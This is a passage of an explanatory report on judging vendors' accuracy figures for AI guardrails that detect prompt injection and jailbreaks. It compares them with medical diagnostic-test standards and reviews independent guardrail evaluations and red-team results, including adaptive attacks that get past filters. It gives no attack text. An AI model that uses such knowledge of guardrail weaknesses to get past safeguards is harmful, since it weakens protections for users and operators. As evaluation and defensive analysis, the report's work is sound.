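QUADAS-2 rightly doesn't combine the ratings into a score, because the contractors' careful labelling can't make up for a threshold chosen to suit the test.

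*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), published in February, replaces the previous version's flow and timing domain with one on analysis and adds an overall judgement. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial for the question, then rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the whole study. Separate ratings would suit guardrail reports, which may include both a sound false-positive rate from real traffic and a catch rate measured on attacks that the vendor's own staff wrote.

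### Why the FDA asks some makers to report "agreement"

Under the FDA's 2007 guidance, makers of diagnostic tests should use the terms "sensitivity" (the share of sick people the test catches) and "specificity" (the share of healthy people it correctly passes) only if they compared the test with a reference standard. That standard has to be the best available method and can't depend on the new test's results.

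If the reference standard is too costly to use on everyone, the maker can apply it to a random subset and adjust the estimates. If no standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to write one, ideally before the maker collects any specimens. If that fails, the maker can only compare the new test with another imperfect test. The maker does the same arithmetic as it would with a reference standard, but should call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

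The change of name matters because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Unlike accuracy, agreement also depends on which test is the basis for comparison. In the FDA's worked example of 220 people, the new test was positive for 44 of the 51 people (86.3%) who had the condition according to the reference standard. The reference standard was positive for 44 of the 45 people (97.8%) who tested positive on the new test. If the reference were another imperfect test, a careless maker could advertise either figure as "agreement", so the FDA asks makers to state how they calculated it.

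It also discourages makers from relying on overall agreement. Suppose two filters screen the same 1,000 messages and each flags five, with no overlap. Their overall agreement is 99%, even though they disagree on every message that either one flagged.

Many guardrail claims would need rewording under this rule. Future AGI reports that Protect is 97.2% accurate on prompt injection, measured against labels that Gemini corrected. Unless the company could show that those labels qualified as a reference standard, it would have to report 97.2% agreement with Gemini instead. Readers would then know to ask how often Gemini is right. A vendor could still claim a catch rate for attacks that a tester planted, or for items that an independent panel labelled.

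The FDA also recommends using the term "specificity" only for results from people on whom doctors would use the test. If a test is meant for patients with a cough, results from healthy volunteers may be worth reporting, but separately and under another name. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells a filter for business email shouldn't give its flag rate on harmless encyclopedia articles as the product's false-positive rate.

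Under the guidance, makers also shouldn't discard results that are neither positive nor negative. One option is to calculate the results twice, counting the unclear cases first as positive and then as negative. Guardrails that return "suspicious" as well as "safe" and "attack" raise the same problem. The FDA also asks for counts next to percentages, such as 490/500 and 98.0%, with a 95% interval for each, which would take a vendor one line of text.

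None of this is binding, and the FDA says makers may use other approaches that satisfy the law. But a company that wants approval to sell a test has a strong reason to follow the advice of the agency that will read its application.

### Antibody tests that makers had checked themselves

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood. Under a policy dated March 16, 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests after validating the tests themselves and notifying the agency, without waiting for authorisation.

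Shah and Shuren, in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, defend the original decision. Doctors weren't supposed to use these tests to diagnose a current infection, so a wrong result seemed less dangerous. Health officials also urgently needed to know how far the virus had spread. The policy limited testing to certified laboratories, and several of these checked commercial kits themselves and used only the kits that were good enough, as a well-staffed buyer of guardrails might.

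By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA they were releasing antibody tests, and by the end of April, 164 had, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. Some makers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests, and others promoted them for diagnosis or home use.

The FDA tightened the policy in May. It gave commercial makers ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data, and it recommended minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity. By then it had authorised 12 tests individually, and more than 200 others were under review or in earlier discussions with the agency. Those others weren't necessarily bad, since the FDA hadn't finished assessing them.

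Government scientists had also started testing kits themselves. The National Cancer Institute had sent the FDA results for 13 kits, and could test products whose makers had never applied for authorisation. Shah and Shuren say a "concerning number" of commercial tests were promoted improperly or performed poorly in the government's evaluation. That number covers both problems, so it doesn't show how many makers had overstated their tests' accuracy.

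In February 2021, Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's work on laboratory tests, called the March policy "flawed". According to MedTech Dive, they concluded that the agency should authorise antibody tests before they reach the market, and said that officials who promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy had contributed to the flood of poor products. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reports that they admitted many of the tests did not work well.

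They proposed that the government, or a body it chose, should evaluate the tests, RAPS reports. Developers would then not have to find patient specimens themselves. This would help small companies with good products as well as expose bad products. A shared, private collection of attacks and harmless messages could similarly help guardrail start-ups that have few customers and little real traffic to test on.

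The episode also produced a useful way to report precision. Shah and Shuren warned that where few people have been infected, even a good antibody test may give at least as many false positives as true ones. The FDA then stated each authorised test's precision at an assumed prevalence of 5%. At that prevalence, a test that catches 95% of past infections has a precision of 83% if its false-positive rate is 1%, but only 50% if the rate is 5%.

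Few towns had a prevalence of exactly 5%, but assuming the same figure for every test let buyers compare them. Guardrail vendors could also agree on an assumed attack rate, such as one in 1,000 messages, and report the resulting precision beside the two error rates.

### Epic's sepsis model meets outside testers

The closest medical parallel to a guardrail is probably Epic Systems' model for warning hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's health-record software. The sepsis model monitors each patient's record, calculates a risk score, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. The model is proprietary, and sepsis is uncommon.

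Epic built and validated the first version of its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2021, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays at their own institution. They measured 0.63.

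At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model generated alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Its precision was 12%, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have done worse, catching 18% of the cases with a precision of 7%, because sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

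Much of the gap between the two results came from the labels. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, though hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A model built this way can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

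Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic could have reported its number honestly and still given hospitals little of the information they wanted.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have suited ordinary doctors and nurses better. The reply partly answers complaints about false alarms. However, a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed, and the area under the curve covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain its fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63.

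Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers said that it found only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. Both figures probably describe the same group, since 183 is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 sepsis cases in the study. The model alerted staff about some 7,000 patients, or 38 for each of the 183. A hospital might accept that many alerts to save lives, but it couldn't make that decision from either figure alone.

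One hospital's result doesn't establish how a product performs elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The range Epic itself reported was at the top of those results.

### The second version of the sepsis model

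Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that addressed several criticisms of the first. It used a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found values of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's figure was about right this time, and the model exceeded it at two of the four systems. The new version also performed better than the first at every site.

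Most of the alerts were still false. The table shows the results when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
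| Catch rate in the analysis | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Catch rate if those count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Wong and colleagues left those cases out on Epic's advice. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time had no usable score. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's scores, and the paper reports it. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will set off a timely alert needs the figure in the last row. Results for a guardrail that skips attachments or very long messages need the same correction.

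The thresholds vary so much that a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, so hospitals can't copy one another's settings, even for the same product. MetroHealth had lower precision than Oregon despite a better area under the curve, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

Another problem is that the new model was already sending alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so make itself more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

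In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model scored patients for almost six months, but clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. Similarly, a guardrail that only logs its verdicts cannot affect the outcomes it is tested against.

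Dutta and colleagues then checked the same model's scores for the same patients against three established definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality rules. Under the training definition, with a threshold chosen to balance false-positive and false-negative rates, the model caught 82.4% of cases with a precision of 11.4%.

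Counting only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign that they suspected sepsis, lowered the area under the curve from 0.89 to 0.75. Using orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off instead hardly changed it from 0.89. Even the improved model seems to get some of its apparent skill from what clinicians have already noticed, though how much depends on which of their actions is used as the cut-off.

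Better evidence has been slow to change what hospitals use. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations, covering 731 hospitals, were running the second version. More than 100 organisations were still running the first. Similarly, a favourable test of a new guardrail version is irrelevant to a customer who hasn't upgraded.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

An attacker can reword a blocked prompt and try again, whereas a disease doesn't change in response to a test result. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks and an attacker sends 20 versions of a prompt, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be lower if similar wordings fail together, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A medical-style study with a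 fixed set of cases measures only the 95%, so guardrails also need tests in which people or programs keep trying to get past them.

Doctors can usually find out later whether they were right. The FDA accepts follow-up as part of a reference standard, and Singh says sepsis is something "we can know occurs with certainty after the fact". A company can sometimes do this with an AI agent by checking the agent's logs to see whether it sent a file to a stranger. But if a planted instruction makes an assistant recommend one supplier over another, the company may never find out.

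Medicine's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because doctors can be certain that a patient was seriously ill and still disagree on what to call the illness. Mass General Brigham recorded sepsis in 2.9% of encounters under one definition and 1.2% under another. Companies that argue over whether a rude or manipulative prompt counts as an attack have a similar problem, and could also publish results under more than one definition.

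The other large difference is that medical regulators can keep a product off the market. The FDA can demand data before a test goes on sale and stop unlawful kits at the border. Guardrail vendors generally don't need a regulator's permission to sell their products, so a buyer can't assume anyone has checked their figures. Medical software doesn't always get close scrutiny either. Epic's first model was in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan results came out, and Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such tools.

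Guardrails are easier to evaluate than medical tests in one respect, because the test material can be reused. A laboratory evaluating an antibody test needs blood from people whose medical history it knows, and each specimen eventually runs out. A tester can run the same 100,000 stored messages through ten guardrails in an afternoon and run them again when a vendor releases an update, provided that the vendors haven't seen the messages in the meantime.

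## Which independent tests of guardrails exist, and what do they show?

Few people outside the vendors have run several commercial guardrails on the same messages and published both catch rates and false-positive rates. Of the two fullest comparisons in this section, one comes from a university and the other from a firm that sells a competing product. Across the two, commercial guardrails caught between 30% and 93% of attacks. In spring 2026, two testing laboratories, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, released plans for larger comparisons, but neither appeared to have published comparative results by early December.

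### The May 2025 academic comparison

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, set out to compare the products on sale in August 2024 that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. They found 13, nine proprietary and four open source. They could download the open ones, but had to ask the other vendors for access, and most did not respond. Their results cover seven products: all four open ones and three of the nine proprietary ones, from Lakera, CalypsoAI and Microsoft. (Their list of limitations counts four proprietary products, but only three appear in the results.)

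The six missing products may be better or worse than the three that took part. A vendor might ignore such a request because it expects to do badly, or because it is a start-up with nobody free to answer. Palit and Woods suggest that testing the whole market would take a larger budget or an organisation with the standing of MITRE.

The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks, for four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. They labeled each prompt by whether they had made it as an attack, so no product influenced the labels. They ran each prompt twice, once alone and once with the application's instructions in front. They also ran a public dataset from the company deepset, and compared the products with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they simply asked whether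 each prompt was malicious.

The table leaves out LangKit, an open toolkit whose two scanners they tested separately. Each cell gives the catch rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Product | Prompt alone | With the application's instructions | deepset's public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0% |
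| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |
| LLM Guard (open) | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Vigil (open) | 51.6% / 9.0% | 41.6% / 4.1% | 45.2% / 1.2% |
| Rebuff (open) | 84.0% / 68.0% | Timed out | 75.6% / 28.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9% / 43.8% | 98.9% / 85.9% | 95.0% / 43.1% |

Palit and Woods named Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall, and their results favor Lakera Guard. When both tools were given the application's instructions along with the prompt, Lakera Guard caught more attacks and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. With the prompt alone, LLM Guard caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, so those results don't show which is the better detector. Lakera Guard was also much faster, taking 0.07 seconds per prompt compared with 1.6 for LLM Guard. Rebuff took 29 seconds, longer than most customers would wait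 for a chatbot to start answering.

In the same study, Lakera's false-positive rate ranged from 0.7% to 14%, depending on which harmless text was tested and whether the application's instructions accompanied it. The researchers' own set had only 121 harmless prompts, so the gap between Lakera's 5.7% and Microsoft's 6.6% is a single prompt. About a quarter of the 121 imitated attack techniques, which probably raised the false-positive rates above those for ordinary messages.

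Adding the instructions may have been unfair to some products. A detector built to find commands in a user's message could reasonably flag one that opens with "You are a translation assistant", because those words would not normally be part of the user's text. That may be why LLM Guard's false-positive rate tripled.

The study's accuracy and F1 scores are almost useless because 75.8% of its prompts were attacks. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8% on accuracy and 86% on F1, and none of the seven products reached either figure. Palit and Woods recognised the problem and marked down GPT-3.5 Turbo and Rebuff for their false alarms, even though both scored well on these measures.

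One of their arguments for buying a separate guardrail rests on inconsistent figures. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped none of the hand-written attacks when the application's instructions were included. But its overall catch rate of 98.9% means it missed only about four of the 379 attacks, and the published percentages imply that 81 of them were hand-written. One of the two figures must be wrong, so the breakdown by type of attack may be unreliable. There is still a case for a separate guardrail, because GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 86% of the harmless prompts in that test.

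The study is now mainly of historical interest because Lakera and CalypsoAI have changed owners and many newer OpenAI models have replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. It still documents how hard it was for two academics to get access to the products. Sendín's Dutch comparison avoided that problem by testing guardrails from large firms, and Liu's comparison avoided it by testing only detectors that anyone can download.

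### GuardBench and Mozilla.ai

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a public body that does not sell guardrails, built GuardBench, a test made from 40 datasets. Five of the datasets were new, and the test covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. When the researchers opened a public leaderboard, versions of IBM's Granite Guardian took six of the top ten places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The top four models scored 85% or 86%, and the Nvidia and Meta models in the top ten scored 76% to 82%.

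IBM had good reason to publicise that its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. It didn't design the test or choose the items, and it had trained the models only on English, so doing well in a test that included four other languages is an achievement. But the count is less impressive than it sounds, because the six are sizes and versions of one family of models, and a company can take more places by releasing more versions without having a better product.

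IBM's article also doesn't explain what the 86% measures, and it gives no false-positive rate. The false-positive rate matters because Granite Guardian did poorly in Lek and colleagues' test of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A customer whose users write such prompts might prefer a model lower on the leaderboard.

Most of GuardBench's datasets already existed, so developers could have trained on some of them, knowingly or not. An IBM researcher said that the models did well on benchmarks IBM "hadn't tested them on". This suggests that IBM didn't tune the models to those benchmarks, but their training set could still have included some of the data.

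Outside testers who use a public dataset can repeat a vendor's contamination problem without knowing it. In a comparison of open guardrails published in November 2025, Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, judged PIGuard effective based on its results on BIPIA. Mozilla.ai had not made PIGuard, but Liu later traced those results largely to PIGuard's training data. To avoid this problem, outside testers have to check the training data or write new test items.

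### SecureIQLab's plan

SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Texas, has the most detailed public plan for a comparative test. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 24 attack scenarios and 8 false-positive scenarios. SecureIQLab wrote the plan to comply with the AMTSO standard, and AMTSO lists the test as AMTSO-LS1-TP193. (The plan itself carries a different number, TP158.)

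Eight of the attack scenarios concern the system's inputs, thirteen its outputs, and three the documents it retrieves. Five have prompt injection in their titles. Others cover leaks of personal data, toxic content, invented citations and attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions. A few test things that many guardrails don't try to do, such as limiting how many requests a user can send. One tests whether "the application" properly encodes web code written by the model, which partly tests the application SecureIQLab builds around the guardrail. A good prompt-injection detector could therefore get a mediocre total score, so the results for individual scenarios are more useful to a buyer who wants only prompt-injection detection.

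The false-positive scenarios are well chosen because they use text that companies handle and that guardrails are likely to flag by mistake. They include security training material that discusses jailbreaks, malicious text quoted for analysis, invoice numbers that look like passwords, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and personnel policies on harassment. But all eight scenarios are difficult by design, so the resulting false-positive rate won't predict how often a product flags ordinary messages.

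SecureIQLab doesn't publish the number of prompts in each scenario, but invites readers to contact it for details. If each false-positive scenario had only one prompt, a product that passed all eight could still have a false-positive rate as high as 31% on similar text. Each scenario probably has many more prompts than that. SecureIQLab also plans to run every test case several times, which shows whether a product is consistent but adds little evidence about how it handles new text.

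Each product runs on its vendor's recommended default settings, with all generally available protections switched on and no custom tuning. SecureIQLab scheduled time for vendors to confirm their configurations more than two weeks before testing began, which should prevent disputes like those between Cylance and Sophos. Using default settings may disadvantage products that need tuning, but buyers learn what they will get on the first day.

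#### A score that isn't a catch rate

SecureIQLab gives partial credit according to whether the product blocks an attack and whether it logs it.

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks and logs the attack | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

The logs are worth testing because a security team needs them to investigate an attack. But three different products could all score 75%: one that blocks and logs three-quarters of the attacks and misses the rest, one that blocks every attack but logs none, and one that logs every attack but blocks only two-thirds. If a vendor advertises a score from this test, a buyer should ask how many attacks the product blocked.

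SecureIQLab also weights the results by risk and relevance to businesses, but the plan doesn't give the weights or explain how false alarms affect the score. The four outcomes in the table apply only to attacks. If false alarms lower the score only slightly, vendors will have the same incentive to over-block that they had in MITRE's earlier evaluations.

#### Which vendors, and how they can leave

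SecureIQLab considered 18 products for the test, including Check Point's Lakera, F5's guardrail, Google's Model Armor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, and products from Akamai, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Lasso Security and SentinelOne. Amazon and Microsoft aren't on the list, although many companies will get a guardrail from one of them with their cloud service. The plan also excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents, so buyers will learn little from the test about some of the newest products.

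A vendor can ask to withdraw on three grounds: its product is outside the test's scope, the product isn't yet generally available, or publishing the result wouldn't serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether to agree. The first two grounds are sensible, but the third is vague, and vendors can use it until the end of the dispute period, by which time they have seen their results.

If SecureIQLab agrees to a withdrawal after testing, it lists the product as "Tested, not published". This is much better than leaving the product out, because buyers can ask the vendor what happened. But they can't tell from the label whether the product did badly or the vendor had a legitimate objection.

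Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results. SecureIQLab will retest a product if the vendor shows that it was misconfigured, and will apply any change in scoring to all products. These are good rules, but SecureIQLab says it won't modify results after publication. NSS Labs had to withdraw its result for CrowdStrike two years after publishing it, so a laboratory should have a way to correct mistakes found after publication.

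#### Who pays, and where the results are

SecureIQLab says the test was independently funded and that no vendor commissioned it. But vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, so SecureIQLab has the same incentive to keep them happy as the antivirus laboratories do.

The plan and AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) both give July 20, 2026, as the planned publication date. A delay wouldn't necessarily indicate a problem. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) shows that SecureIQLab's comparison of 12 web application firewalls took more than seven months from its start to its publication on August 3, 2026. A guardrail test that began in early April and took as long would have finished in mid-November. Only one of the 12 vendors in the firewall comparison accepted the disclosure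 duties of a "participant" under AMTSO's rules.

### F5's 98.36%

F5 (2026) announced on March 23 that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a test by SecureIQLab. F5 called the test independent, but it says on the report's download page that it "engaged" SecureIQLab to carry it out, so "commissioned" is a better description. SecureIQLab may still have chosen the attacks and counted the results without interference.

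F5 deserves credit for publishing the counts. The test used nearly 20,000 attacks, so chance has little effect on the percentage, at least for attacks of the same kind. But F5's announcement doesn't give a false-positive rate for this test, so readers can't tell how much harmless text the product would block at the same settings.

F5 also gives results for five of the ten attack categories, from 98.68% to 99.72%. All five are above the overall score, so the product must have scored below it on the other five combined, averaging about 97.4% if all ten categories were the same size. That would still be a good result, but a buyer should ask which categories those were.

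The same announcement includes a second SecureIQLab test, in which F5 combined the guardrail with its web-application firewall. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for the guardrail in the first test. The share that got through was about seven times as high, even though the laboratory and vendor were the same. The tests used different attacks and setups, so both figures could be correct. But a customer who saw only the first result would expect far fewer attacks to get through than the second suggests.

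The results are also far from the 30% of attacks that CalypsoAI's Moderator caught in Palit and Woods' study, before F5 bought the company. F5 may have improved or replaced the technology, and Palit and Woods' attacks may have been harder. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require running the current product on both sets of attacks.

F5 is also one of the 18 vendors that SecureIQLab considered for its comparative test. In its test plan, SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts of interest in selecting vendors. F5 paid for an earlier test, which doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, but the comparative report should mention the payment if it includes F5.

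Five days before announcing its score, F5 acknowledged in a post, *Setting the standard* (2026), that the industry had no broadly accepted, rigorous standard for testing whether AI security controls work. The score doesn't refute that, because it is one laboratory's measurement of one product. Buyers can't compare it with a rival's score until the rival takes the same test.

### NSS Labs' plan

NSS Labs (2026) released its own methodology on April 28. It covers eight areas:

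- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience under stress
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their tools
- logging and auditing
- speed and capacity
- use with different models

The test will run hundreds of thousands of variations on attacks. These provide less evidence than the same number of independent attacks would, because a product that catches one version of an attack will often catch the next. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variations of each of 300 attacks, and the results for variations of the same attack have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for related test items, the 300,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. That is still a large test, and variations can reveal whether a small change in wording gets an attack through.

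NSS Labs won't give vendors full details of the test cases in advance. This is a clear advantage over public datasets and MITRE's evaluations, as long as NSS Labs writes new attacks for each round.

NSS Labs will test each product only on the features that its vendor has publicly documented, and doesn't intend to name a single winner. This is reasonable, because a filter sold only to stop leaks of personal data shouldn't fail a test for not blocking jailbreaks. But it also lets vendors influence what the laboratory tests. A product that does well on its three documented features could look better than one that does slightly worse on eight, even if the second protects its customers from far more. A vendor could also drop a weak feature from its documentation before the test. Readers will need to see the untested areas next to the scores, and NSS Labs says its results will highlight which capabilities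 each product supports.

Several companies with an interest in the outcome have helped NSS Labs with its work on AI security. The lead partner for the test is Keysight, which sells network-testing equipment and software. NSS Labs (2026) also wrote two papers for buyers with Amazon, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One paper lists questions that buyers should ask vendors. Vendors can help write good questions because they know their products well, but they are unlikely to suggest the ones they would find hardest to answer.

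NSS Labs' recent work on other products gives some idea of what its guardrail reports could contain. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) covers a service that screens companies' internet traffic. The report names the exact version tested, states that the product ran on its recommended or default settings, and gives counts for both kinds of error. The product missed 66 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate ones. No guardrail vendor discussed so far reports all of this in one place.

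In November 2025, NSS Labs tested seven rival firewalls together and found that their security effectiveness ranged from 46% to almost 100%. It rated the Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks firewalls "Caution" because attackers could disguise their traffic to get past them. Both companies fixed the faults, and within three weeks NSS Labs had retested the products and raised their ratings to "Recommended". A quick retest of a guardrail would be convincing only if the laboratory used new attacks.

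### The Chinese AI firewall test

In September 2026, a laboratory at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state standards body, announced its first test results for "AI firewalls". Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G was one of the first in China to meet the requirements of T/CCIA006-2026, a standard for such products, according to *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Eastday (东方网).

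A published standard has an advantage over a laboratory's private test plan, because every vendor can read the requirements and every product has to meet the same ones. But the article reports only that Huawei's product passed, without giving a catch rate, a false-positive rate or the number of test items, or mentioning any product that failed. It also reads like company publicity, with far more about the strengths of Huawei's product than about the test.

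The product may not be a guardrail in the sense used here. The article describes a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic, including AI-generated attacks. It doesn't mention prompt injection or checks on what a language model writes. A buyer who sees "certified AI firewall" should ask whether the product protects AI systems or only uses AI. The certificate could be good evidence for a product that uses AI but irrelevant to one that protects AI systems.

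### Palo Alto Networks' test of cloud guardrails

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested the guardrails built into three cloud platforms before March 10, 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, Prisma AIRS. Unit 42's report, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, doesn't name the three platforms, and it links to Palo Alto Networks' own AI security products. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model on each platform.

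| Input filter | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) |

For most purposes, Platform 2 has the best balance between catching jailbreaks and avoiding false alarms. Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms, 95 of them on mathematics questions. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, about 60% of Platform 2's alarms would be real, compared with 7% of Platform 3's.

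Unit 42 reported that one of the three platforms did well on both measures, though Palo Alto Networks, its employer, would have had a better sales argument if all three had done badly. It also left Palo Alto Networks' own product out of the comparison. The results therefore don't look like a rival's attempt to discredit the competition. Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, which may have spared the cloud providers some embarrassment, but customers can't use the results to choose a platform and the providers can't point out mistakes in the setup.

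The output filters blocked only three harmful responses across all three platforms. In many cases the language model had itself refused the request, so there was nothing harmful to block, and the low count doesn't necessarily mean that the filters are ineffective. To measure an output filter's catch rate, a tester needs to run it on responses known to be harmful and count how many it blocks.

The choice of prompts also affects the figures. Unit 42 took its jailbreaks from a public collection of 300 and kept only the 123 that people had judged successful in earlier tests, which makes the test more relevant. But the providers could have seen that collection, and newer attacks might get through more often. The harmless prompts came from four datasets of photography descriptions, encyclopedia questions, mathematics and computer code, so the low false-positive rates of Platforms 1 and 2 may not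 hold for business email or the output of agents' tools.

### Mindgard and the limit of fixed attacks

Mindgard sells security testing, so unlike a guardrail vendor, it benefits from doubts about guardrails. In *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, Mindgard says it has yet to see a guardrail that its testers couldn't bypass with attacks adapted to the product. It also says several customers found a large gap between a vendor's advertised detection rate and the product's performance against determined attackers. It gives no numbers for either claim and doesn't name the products.

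The first claim is plausible, but buyers can't learn much from it about how good the products are. A patient tester will eventually get past a guardrail that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, as well as one that stops half. Buyers need to know how many attempts it took, how skilled the testers were and what they achieved once past the filter. The second claim may reflect selection bias, since customers who are happy with their guardrail have less reason to contact Mindgard.

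Mindgard also compares vendors' accuracy claims to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. That comparison goes too far without evidence, because Volkswagen's cars detected the test and changed their behaviour, whereas a guardrail vendor may just have tested against easy attacks. Mindgard's practical advice is better. It tells buyers to ask which datasets the vendor used for training, test the guardrail on their own systems, and keep testing after purchase. It also recommends hiring independent testers, which is good advice even though Mindgard would profit from it.

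Most of the results in this section, including those from Palit and Woods, GuardBench and Unit 42, come from fixed sets of attacks written or collected before the test. Defences that score well on fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt to the defence. In 2026, a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported an attack success rate of 0.00%, but an outside researcher later succeeded in a small sample.

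Fixed attacks are still the easiest way to compare products fairly, because every product faces the same ones. NSS Labs and SecureIQLab plan to go only partly beyond fixed attacks. NSS Labs calls its approach "adversarial" because vendors don't know the attacks in advance, but the attacks may not change in response to what each product blocks. SecureIQLab plans to combine automated attacks with manual ones by skilled testers, who could adapt as they go. But if its testers spend two days on one product and two hours on another, the second may look safer only because they gave up sooner. SecureIQLab's report would need to state how long testers spent on each product and how many attacks they tried.

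## Can a vendor be held to its accuracy figure?

In the United States, a vendor that advertises a figure such as "99% caught" must already have evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive advertising, has enforced this rule against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv, whose AI products resemble guardrails in some way. None of them had to pay a fine or publish its evidence. A buyer who wants to hold a vendor to a figure will usually have to write it into the contract.

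### A reasonable basis, before the claim

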